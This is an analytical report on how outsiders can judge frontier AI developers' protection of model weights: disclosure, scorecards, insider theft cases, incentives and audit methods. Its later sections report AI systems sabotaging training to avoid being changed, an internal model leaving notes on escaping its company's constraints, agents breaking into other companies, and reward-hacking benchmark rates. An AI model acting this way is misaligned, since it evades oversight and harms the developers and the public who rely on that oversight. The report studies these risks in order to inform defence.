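As a hypothetical example, suppose that companies without multiparty control never claim to have it, and that an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that any given company has it. Out of 100 such companies, 50 would have the control. If 70% of those say so, 35 disclose it and 15 stay silent, as do the 50 without it. Of the 65 silent companies, 15 have the control, so the estimate for a silent company falls to about 23%.

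If only 20% of the 50 companies with the control say so, the other 40 are silent. With the 50 companies that lack it, that makes 90 silent companies. The estimated chance that a silent company has the control then falls only from 50% to about 44%, so an outsider learns very little from its silence.

For a starting estimate *p* and a disclosure rate *d*, the estimate after silence is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The starting estimate matters as much as the disclosure rate:

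| Starting estimate | After silence, if 70% of companies with the control say so | After silence, if 20% say so |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 7% | about 17% |
| 50% | about 23% | about 44% |
| 80% | about 55% | about 76% |

An outsider who was initially 80% confident that the company had the control would still think it probably did, even at the higher disclosure rate. Under these assumptions, silence always lowers the estimate, but whether the outsider should conclude that the company probably lacks the control depends on what else the outsider knows.

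Outsiders cannot tell from the public record what share of the companies that have a security control disclose it. Of the six developers discussed here, Anthropic says it requires a second person's approval for access to weights, and OpenAI says it does so for unreleased models. If both claims are true and no other company has the control, the disclosure rate is 100%. If all six have it, the rate is 33%. To choose between these figures, an outsider would need to know which of the silent companies have the control, but the rate was supposed to help determine that.

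How much a company's silence shows also depends on how much it usually discloses. DeepSeek publishes almost nothing about its internal security, so it probably wouldn't mention multiparty control even if it had it. Meta and xAI have each listed several protections for their weights. Multiparty control would have fitted naturally into either list, so its omission is stronger evidence that they lack it. Awkwardly, this means silence on a single point counts more against a company that has disclosed more.

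This does not mean that DeepSeek is more likely to have the control. An outsider may start with a lower estimate for DeepSeek because it left a database open to the internet in January 2025. Someone who starts at 20%, and assumes that few companies with the control disclose it, would lower the estimate to 17% because of DeepSeek's silence. Nearly all of the doubt comes from the earlier evidence about DeepSeek's security.

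Silences on several topics are also not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company is well protected in general, and the company has said nothing about approvals, insiders, agents or audits. With a starting estimate of 50% and a disclosure rate of 70%, counting each silence separately would lower the estimate to below 1%. But a single decision never to discuss security would explain all four silences. In that case, the outsider should count them as one, which lowers the estimate only to 23%.

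Silence in answer to a direct question is usually more informative, because the company has noticed the question and decided not to reply. But the company may have a policy of ignoring questionnaires. Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI declined to prepare a report for the 2025 transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM, whose researchers collected the evidence themselves. Yet Anthropic had by then published a more detailed account of access to model weights than any of the other five developers.

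### Zeros on the White House commitments

Published scorecards often convert a company's silence into a numerical score. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments negotiated with the White House, including one to protect unreleased and proprietary model weights. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on whether they had kept their commitments.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three are about model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for them, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. None specifically covers multiparty control. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded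 leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

In the paper's summary, the average score for weight security is 17%, the lowest for any commitment, and 11 companies score zero. The paper's table has an average of 23% and ten zeros because Palantir, a software company, receives full marks on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as a zero produces the summary's figures.

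A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient documentation. They state that a company may have kept its promise without publishing evidence, and that most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. Google, for example, received no point for weight cybersecurity or insider threats, but it seems unlikely that it had no cybersecurity protecting its models. Its engineers wrote the handbook guidance on multiparty control.

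The low average is also weak evidence about frontier developers, because many of the zeros belong to companies such as Adobe, Apple and Salesforce. The researchers doubt that a commitment on weights makes sense for companies that largely do not develop models. Of the developers discussed here, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 67%, Google 33% and Meta zero. The study did not cover xAI or DeepSeek, which were not signatories.

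Meta scored zero in the study by Wang and colleagues. They gave it no credit for insider protection because it had stated an intention without evidence that it had acted. They also found no stated practices for protecting the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could download after release. In April 2026, Meta published its five practices, including limits on access to weights. Under the same rules, this page would probably earn Meta at least one point and perhaps two, raising its score to 33% or 67%, even if it had followed all five practices for years. The study therefore measures what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

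### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index has a much wider scope, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance.

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. They used company documents, news reports, the results of outside benchmarks, and a survey they sent to the companies in April. Seven independent experts then graded the companies. Each expert covered the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

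| Company | Weight security score, Wang and colleagues (end of 2024) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Returned the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 67% | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 33% (as Google) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 0% | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| xAI | Not scored | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
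| DeepSeek | Not scored | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |

OpenAI has a C in the index's grade table and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but a C+ in one passage of the index's text. The institute had apparently not published a later edition by early December 2026.

The two Fs given to xAI and DeepSeek reflect a mixture of model behaviour, published plans, openness and conduct, not how well the companies guard their models. The institute writes that it cannot assess practices such as investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. xAI received an F for current harms, for example, after reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of others, including minors. That is a serious failing, but it does not show who can copy Grok's weights.

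The index's closest indicator to internal security covers how companies monitor and control models in internal use. It is one of four indicators in the existential safety area. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all received an F in that area, so the grade does not distinguish the company that answered the survey from the two that did not.

A company that ignores the survey can lose credit directly, because returning it is one of the indicators used in the grades. Reviewers also have less evidence about that company in other areas. Most of the survey dealt with whistleblowing and outside testing, but three questions dealt with internal deployment. A company with good answers to those three questions would not have benefited from them unless it returned the survey.

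xAI's fall illustrates the difficulty. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), its score was slightly above those of Meta and DeepSeek. By July 2026 it had lost 0.52 points. Between the editions, xAI stopped returning the survey, the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel. Any of these could have contributed, and none would require a change in xAI's internal security.

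The index also leaves out anything published after its cut-off date. xAI's framework of 30 June, which lists protections for weights, came four weeks too late for the reviewers. The July disclosures of break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also came too late. They revealed serious gaps in containment at the two companies with the highest grades, which the index had not captured.

The index measures a mix of safety practice and disclosure, but it does not measure weight security. When its reviewers credited Google DeepMind for mapping its security levels soundly onto RAND's, they were judging the company's published framework.

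A general transparency score is also a poor guide to how much a company has disclosed about its internal security. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and xAI 14, the joint lowest score, although xAI has published more than DeepSeek about its internal security. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), includes an indicator for whether a developer discloses its measures against theft of its weights, but this is one of 100 indicators and barely changes a company's total.

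Outsiders depend less on disclosure when they can test the product. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of 17 benchmarks run by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. One tests reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan could obtain xAI's result without xAI answering a survey. But the published benchmarks cover how models behave, and access to Grok does not let a tester probe the system that controls its weights.

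### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A company's published claims also don't prove what it does in practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

The earlier calculation can include false claims. Suppose 10% of companies without multiparty control say they have it, and 70% of companies with it say so. In a group of 100 companies split evenly between the two, there would be 35 true claims and 5 false ones, so a claim would raise the estimated chance that a company has the control from 50% to about 88%. If only 20% of the companies with the control say so, there would be 10 true claims and still 5 false ones, and a claim would raise the estimate to only about 67%. Claims therefore deserve less trust when most companies with the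 control don't mention it.

A company may describe a measure before it has finished building it, which is probably a bigger problem than outright lying. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic its point for weight cybersecurity partly because a 2023 document said the company was implementing two-party controls. Anthropic's October 2024 policy still listed two-person approval for access to weights as a plan. Anthropic may therefore have received the point for unfinished work, while Meta lost a point for stating only an intention.

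A company can also have a rule that fails, as xAI's review of changes to Grok's instructions did in May 2025. If xAI had truthfully said that it required review, outsiders still would not have learned how easily one person could avoid it.

Promises about the future are even weaker evidence. According to Axios, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The institute also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that their companies' conduct did not match. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

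Employees can correct a false claim about an internal rule, since they know whether the rule exists. They are more likely to do so if they can speak safely, so a company's claim is weaker evidence when its staff are afraid to contradict it. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, while Meta and Google DeepMind have shared or published some related information. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

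A detailed claim is somewhat more credible because staff can contradict more of it if it is false. Anthropic describes each step of a request for access to its weights, and staff who make such requests would notice at once if any of the description were untrue. Anthropic also admits that its standard does not cover insiders who can reach the weights, which a company inventing its security would be unlikely to volunteer. Meta says only briefly that it limits access, so its staff have much less to contradict.

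## How much risk the least protected developer adds

Weak security at one developer matters to everyone else if a theft there could do harm far outside the company. The argument for concentrating on the least protected developer goes like this:

1. Several developers hold models that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. One theft, or one system that escapes its developer's control, is enough to cause it.
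3. Attackers choose the easiest target.
4. The least protected developer therefore largely sets the total risk.

The argument also depends on developers differing a good deal in their security, and they probably do. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of the SL5 task force, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few had perhaps begun on SL4, while some seemed to be at a much lower level. She presented this as her informal impression and did not say which companies were at which level.

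### Weakest links

Economists call a shared benefit a weakest-link good if the smallest contribution determines how much of it everyone gets. Varian's example in *System Reliability and Free Riding* is a city wall that attackers can climb over at its lowest point, so only the height there matters. In other cases, a wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort, or a city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters. Jack Hirshleifer first compared these three cases in 1983.

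When a city wall protects only as well as its lowest point, a builder gains nothing by building higher than the neighbour who builds least. Varian shows that the wall's height depends on the builder who gains least from a safe city relative to the cost of building. If builders' costs differ, the wall tends to get lower as more join, because the group is more likely to include someone for whom building is very expensive. In the same way, a new frontier developer with little reason to spend on security could make the whole field less safe.

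People have less reason to free ride, or leave the work to others, on a weakest-link good, because nobody else can make up for the part they neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found less free riding under this rule than under the other two rules they tested. But this helps only if every participant wants the shared benefit. A developer that would suffer little from a theft of its own model may not care how weak its security is.

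The theft of AI models fits the strict weakest-link rule only loosely, because a thief can still succeed at a well-protected developer. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the weakest-link good as the extreme case of a broader "weaker-link" type, in which low contributions matter more than high ones but both matter.

### An example with five developers

Suppose five developers face yearly theft risks of 2%, 2%, 2%, 10% and 20%. These numbers are illustrative. If the thefts are independent, the chance that no developer suffers a theft that year is 0.98³ × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 32%.

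| Improvement | Chance of at least one theft | Expected loss if a theft from a best-protected developer does ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 32% | 0.90 |
| Halve the three lowest risks | about 30% | 0.60 |
| Halve the 10% risk | about 28% | 0.85 |
| Halve the 20% risk | about 24% | 0.80 |

Halving the risk at the least protected developer lowers the chance of a theft by about 8 percentage points, while halving the risk at each of the three best-protected developers lowers that chance by only 2 points in total.

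The contrast is sharper if the thefts are not independent. Suppose that any attacker who can rob one developer also robs every developer with weaker protection. The strict weakest-link rule then applies, and the chance of at least one theft equals the highest risk, 20%. Halving the three lowest risks would not change that chance, but halving the highest would cut it to 10%.

The last column of the table multiplies each developer's yearly risk of theft by the harm a theft would do, set at 1 for the two less protected developers and 10 for the other three. The expected yearly loss is 0.6 for the three best-protected developers together and 0.3 for the other two. The best-protected three therefore account for two thirds of the expected loss, and halving their risks would reduce it by three times as much as halving the highest single risk.

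Which improvement is more valuable therefore depends on how much more harm a theft from a leader would do. The two improvements are equally valuable if it would do about 3.3 times as much harm.

### How far the less protected developers trail

The companies that disclose less about their security are far behind in some skills. In Meta's July 2026 tests, Muse Spark 1.1 almost never completed a multi-stage cyberattack, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed about one in four. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Meta's model would be much less useful to a thief who wanted it for difficult hacking, so the harm ratio for this kind of misuse could well be above 3.3.

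A trailing model can still be dangerous. Muse Spark 1.1 did well on easier hacking exercises and reportedly broke into a real service. The gap between models may also be much smaller for other kinds of harm. Meta could not rule out that the first Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help with chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic had a similar worry about Claude Opus 4. If both worries are justified, a thief who wanted such a weapon might get about as much help from either model. With a harm ratio of 1, the least protected developer in the example would account for more than half of the expected loss.

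Gaps in capability also close. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at about seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. On a measure that doubles every five months, a developer ten months behind would have a quarter of the leaders' ability. If that pace held, it would reach the leaders' present level ten months later, and its security would then have to protect a model that capable. Benchmarks of released models may also miss a stronger one that a company has kept in-house.

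A single theft could be enough to cause a disaster, but it might not be, because the thief would still need computing power and, for a weapon, materials and practical skill. The leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024 are not known to have caused a disaster. Those models were much weaker than current ones, so their leaks are weak evidence of what a thief could do with a model that its own developer rates as high risk.

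### If the least protected developer publishes its weights

If the developer with the 20% risk published all its models for anyone to download, nobody would need to steal them. The developer would drop out of the theft calculation, and the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 15%. But the danger from its models would not fall, because any attacker could then be certain of getting them, whereas thieves previously had a 20% chance.

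Publishing some models also reduces what a thief can gain by stealing others, because a stolen model is useful only for what the best public models cannot already do. This weakens the argument most for closed developers that are some way behind the leaders. If xAI's or Meta's closed models were barely better than DeepSeek's published ones, stealing them would add little danger, however easy it was.

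Thiergart thinks security would remain important even if Chinese developers caught up and kept publishing their weights. Her main reason is sabotage, which publishing finished weights does nothing to prevent. Once AI models do much of the research on their successors, a country might gain more by quietly damaging a rival's work than by copying it, and stolen research secrets would help it choose where to strike. A developer that lost weeks or months at that point might never catch up, although Thiergart admits that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be.

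### Whether attackers switch targets

Opportunistic attackers plausibly choose the easiest target. A criminal group that wants any capable model without safeguards has no reason to spend months attacking Anthropic if another company leaves a server open. Attackers who want something specific have fewer targets to choose from. For example, a rival developer may want one company's training method. An intelligence service with enough staff doesn't need to choose, because it can attack every developer at once.

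Insiders can hardly switch at all. They already work somewhere, and they take what they can reach there.

Even a flexible thief would weigh a model's value against the difficulty of stealing it. Suppose each developer in the example faces one serious attempt a year, so that its yearly risk equals the attempt's chance of success, and suppose a model's value to the thief equals the harm it could do. The expected value of an attempt is then 0.2 × 1 for the least protected developer and 0.02 × 10 for a leader. Both equal 0.2, so the thief has no reason to prefer the easier target.

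If the least protected developer now halves its risk, an attempt there is worth only 0.1, and the thief may target a leader instead. In that case, thefts become rarer but more damaging. The chance of at least one falls to about 17%, but the expected loss returns to about 0.9, its level before any developer improved its security.

Economists have long recognised that theft is a special case. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study companies whose safety depends partly on what other companies do. Their main model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, though they note that terrorists may respond to new precautions. In an earlier version of the paper, they list theft protection among problems that differ in structure from fire or computer security. A visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door, whereas a sprinkler makes the neighbouring flat safer.

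Hidden precautions avoid this problem. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a device that tracks stolen cars and that thieves cannot detect. Because any car might have one, it also protects owners who don't. Secrecy about AI security could have a similar effect if thieves cannot tell which developer is the weakest. But secrecy helps only while thieves have to guess, and a capable attacker can probe a company's systems, which outside researchers generally cannot do without permission.

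Public cases of AI theft are too few to show how often thieves switch targets. The best-documented case involved an insider at a company with a strong reputation for security.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. They were know-how and did not include model weights.

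Meanwhile, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he later founded his own. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also alleged an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China.

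A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In closing arguments, his lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends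 With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

A developer can protect one asset well and leave another exposed. A two-person rule for model weights would not have stopped Ding, because he took no weights. Alarms for terabytes of outgoing data would probably have missed the few hundred documents he copied. He kept copying for about a year at a company that, in Thiergart's words, "most people look to as one of the leaders in security".

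The Google case is public because someone detected the theft and prosecutors could prove it. At a developer with little internal monitoring, the same conduct might never have come to light, so the case does not show that insiders are a bigger problem at Google than elsewhere.

### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 Tian Keyu, an intern at TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, interfered with model training without stealing anything. ByteDance said he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It dismissed him in August and sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's statement that the interference affected a research project, not its official projects or other business.

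Tian admits that he stopped a fellow intern's programs but disputes the scale and the motive. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, reports what he said in a podcast. Tian said he had an AI model write a program that stopped or stalled the other intern's jobs, and that he used it about five times in roughly ten days. He said he was retaliating because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages.

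Former colleagues disputed that account in a document they circulated after the podcast. They alleged that the interference lasted about four months and affected two projects, one of them using around a hundred graphics processors. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) sets out both accounts and reports that ByteDance has appealed against the ruling. ByteDance has called rumours of damage to more than 8,000 processors seriously exaggerated.

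On either account, one junior person with ordinary access disrupted training more than once before the company stopped him. Sabotage that makes jobs crash or hang is also among the easier kinds to notice. Someone who slightly corrupted a model's training data might leave every program running normally.

### Harm without a theft

An insider who misuses a model does so at the company where they work, and an AI agent starts from the systems it already has access to, so neither picks the developer with the weakest security. The risk each developer adds depends on what its models can do, how heavily it uses them and how much misuse goes unnoticed.

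A leader can therefore add more of this risk than a careless rival. Suppose agents at two companies attempt harmful actions at the same rate per task. The first company runs 20 times as many tasks, and its monitoring stops 80% of the harmful actions, while the second company's monitoring stops none. The first company still lets through four times as many harmful actions as the second. Real agents at the two companies may behave quite differently, but a company that uses agents much more needs much better monitoring to offset the extra use.

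When an insider or executive misuses an internal model, the risk depends mostly on how capable the model is. Someone using the world's best model without safeguards could do more damage than a thief with a weaker one. That person might work at the company with the strictest rules on copying weights, since those rules would not stop them from giving the model instructions.

**Sabotage of training** no longer requires a person. Transformer notes that a model could skew its developer's research by adjusting a few numbers, burying inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends. It might do so without hostile intent, for example because it had worked out that it could finish its task only if it avoided being changed. Opportunities for such sabotage are growing quickly at the leading companies. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its computing power used to write internal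 AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months.

Weak security probably matters most when **an agent acts unnoticed**. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. OpenAI found the notes, but a developer that does not record what its agents write might have had the same problem without knowing it. The public incidents of 2026 mostly involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which run very capable agents and also publish more about them than other developers do. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this pattern is due to the agents and how much to the publishing.

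### How competition can punish the more careful developer

A developer pays the full cost of its own security but receives only part of the benefit. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay to find it. Nevo acknowledges that companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. But these reasons depend on what the company would lose, which may be far less than the harm to everyone else.

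Kunreuther and Heal show that one company's neglect can also make security less worth buying for another. In their example, two companies each face a possible loss of 1,000. A company without protection has a 20% chance of causing this loss to itself and a 10% chance of passing it on to the other. Protection costs 185 and prevents only the losses that start at the company that buys it. A second loss does no further damage.

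| | The other company buys protection | The other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying protection | 185 | 185 + 100 = 285 |
| Cost of going without | 200 | 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 |

Buying protection is cheaper by 15 if the other company also buys it, but going without is cheaper by 5 if the other company doesn't, because protection cannot stop a loss that comes from the other company. Each company therefore does best by copying the other. They can both buy protection and pay 185 each, or both go without and lose an average of 280 each, and neither can improve on the second outcome by acting alone.

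When one company's failure can damage everyone, as with a virus on a computer network, each additional unprotected company gives the others less reason to buy protection. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula, protection is worth buying at a price of up to 200 for a company on its own, 180 with one unprotected neighbour, and about 131 with four. A stolen AI model that attackers used against shared infrastructure would have a similar effect, though nobody has measured the formula's probabilities for real developers.

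The model leaves out the race between developers. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leaders don't follow. It spends more money than they do, and he estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. It also loses time. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable. Suppose milder measures slow a developer's research by 10%. After a year it is 1.2 months behind where it would have been, and its models are about 15% weaker on a measure that doubles every five months. Customers who buy the best model might then go elsewhere.

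The published policies already show some of this pressure. Google DeepMind may accept less than its recommended security if that is no worse than the security of comparable models, and Anthropic no longer promises to reach an SL4-like standard on its own. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run to strengthen its safeguards. But its own agents had just attacked another company, and a developer without such an incident might have been less willing to wait.

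In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a fine of only slightly more than 5 for going without protection, or a subsidy of the same size for buying it, would make protection the better choice whatever the other company did. A credible promise from one company to buy protection would also give the other a reason to buy it. Making companies pay for the losses they pass on would be a stronger incentive, because protection would then be worth buying at prices up to 300. But someone has to establish where a loss began, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that investigators needed months of expert work to trace the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Tracing a cyberattack to a particular stolen model could be at least as hard.

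A badly designed rule could also add to the pressure. Fist and colleagues want any policy on automated AI research to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers and countries. A requirement that only careful companies obeyed would put them at a disadvantage, and might let a less careful company take the lead. If the least protected developer in the five-company example swapped capability levels with one of the leaders, while each kept its own security, the expected loss would rise from 0.9 to about 2.5.

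## What an outside assessor would need to see

Nobody can tell from public documents which developer is least protected. An outside assessor, a person or body that checks a developer's claims and is independent of it, could get closer to an answer by examining the company as well as its models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

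### Why testing the model is not enough

An assessor can't judge a company's internal security by testing its model, because the model would give the same answers whether one employee or five had to approve a copy of the weights, and whether or not the company reviewed what its agents did. Published weights, such as DeepSeek's, also don't show who could copy or alter them before release, or who can copy the company's next model.

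Outside tests are not usually designed to assess a developer's internal security. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents them as extra evidence about what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Even these things are hard to establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour in other settings.

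Deeper access to the model would not close the gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access by how much of the model evaluators can reach, how much the company tells them and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels:

- At AL1, evaluators send requests, read the answers and get minimal information.
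- At AL2, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information.
- At AL3, they can inspect all of the model's internals, train it further and get comprehensive information about it.

Outside evaluators get anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with months at AL3, an evaluator could learn exactly how dangerous a stolen copy would be without learning how many employees could steal one.

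Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses the model. Outside testers have also usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests at that stage could not have caught it.

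### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence an assessor could collect forms a ladder. Each step up requires more access and leaves less to trust.

| Evidence | What it can confirm about multiparty control | What it can confirm about internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company claims to have a rule | The company claims to monitor certain activity |
| Document review | A written rule names the approvers, the exceptions and the emergency bypass | A written plan lists the systems covered and who answers alarms |
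| Staff interviews | Staff know the rule and describe following it | Staff can describe real alarms and what they did about them |
| Inspection of settings and logs | The inspected systems enforce the rule, and recorded copies had the required approvals | The recording is switched on, and past alarms led to a response within a known time |
| Authorised test inside the company | Particular attempts to get around the rule failed | Staff noticed particular attempts and stopped them in time |

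The lower steps remain useful to an assessor with access to the higher ones. Documents show which settings to inspect, and staff may know about a route to the weights that nobody wrote down.

### Checking that no single person can export the weights

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific claims that an assessor tries to verify or disprove. "No single person can export the weights" is such a claim, but the assessor first has to settle what it means. A "person" might include an administrator, a contractor or an AI agent using an employee's account. "The weights" might mean only the released model, or also every saved version from training and the helpful-only variant. "Can" makes the claim especially hard to confirm, because one person might be able to export the weights even if nobody ever has.

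A **public statement** shows only that the company has made the claim, and the claim may cover less than it seems to. For example, Anthropic says that a second party authorises access for a limited time, but this does not rule out someone making several copies during that time.

Documents can quickly disprove the claim that no one person can export the weights. For example, the written procedure might let an on-call engineer approve their own emergency request. The assessor should ask for the rule, the list of exceptions, and a diagram of every place where the company stores weights, including backups and servers run by partners. If the documents contain no gap, the assessor knows that the company designed a sound rule, but not whether its computers enforce it.

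The assessor could interview an engineer, an approver and a storage administrator separately, asking each to describe the last copy of the weights they dealt with. Differences between their answers may reveal that approvers sign requests without reading them, or that people share a login when they are in a hurry. Interviews are less useful if the company chooses who takes part, and even a frank employee may not know every route to the weights.

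The assessor can inspect settings to list every account that can read the full files or rewrite the access rules. If any account can do either without approval, the claim is false, whatever the written policy. Otherwise, the claim holds for the inspected systems on that day. The inspection would miss a copy on a server the company has forgotten.

Logs add evidence of whether past copies were approved. Suppose an assessor picks 60 recorded copies at random and finds two approvals for each. If 5% of all recorded copies lacked a second approval, the chance of picking none of them would be less than 5%, so the true share is probably lower. But one unapproved copy is enough for a theft. If the log lists 1,000 copies and one of them lacked approval, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. A program that compares every logged copy with its approvals would find it. Neither method would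 find a copy that was never logged, so the assessor should also compare the log with records of network traffic.

In an authorised test, the company could give the assessor an ordinary employee's account, and later an administrator's. The assessor would then try to export a dummy file with the same size and protections as the weights. Both sides would agree in advance on what is off limits, and someone at the company could stop the test. One successful export would disprove the claim, but a failure would show only that this assessor did not succeed with those accounts in the time allowed. The report should therefore state who the assessor was, which accounts they used and how long they had.

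The test can also include requests that approvers ought to refuse, provided the approvers don't know which requests are part of the test. An honest approver who wrongly approves one bad request in five, as the earlier calculation assumed, would still refuse ten in a row about 11% of the time if each decision were independent. The assessor would need 14 refusals in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

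### What security certificates cover

Developers most readily cite their SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates, and both involve real outside checks. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with published security criteria. The company may also include criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its data processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months to a year.

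ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and keeps reviewing the result. The standard lists 93 controls, including the separation of conflicting duties and limits on privileged accounts. The company may leave out controls if it can justify doing so. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

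Under both schemes, the company decides which part of its business the audit covers and has much freedom in choosing its controls. Neither scheme requires two people to give approval before model weights are copied, or requires the auditor to try to steal anything. A developer could therefore hold both certificates even if one engineer could copy its best model alone.

A full SOC 2 Type II report could be good evidence. If a developer listed two-person approval among its controls, the auditor would check the relevant settings and records and note any failures. Companies usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public learns only that it exists. Anthropic and xAI both cite such audits, and could make those citations much more informative by saying whether the audits covered the systems that store their weights and whether the auditor tested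 a two-person rule there.

### Proposals for graded audits

Brundage and colleagues propose audits designed for frontier developers, in which outsiders would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including its information security and internal use of AI. They warn against judging a company by one component, such as by checking the main store of weights but overlooking a backup.

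The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
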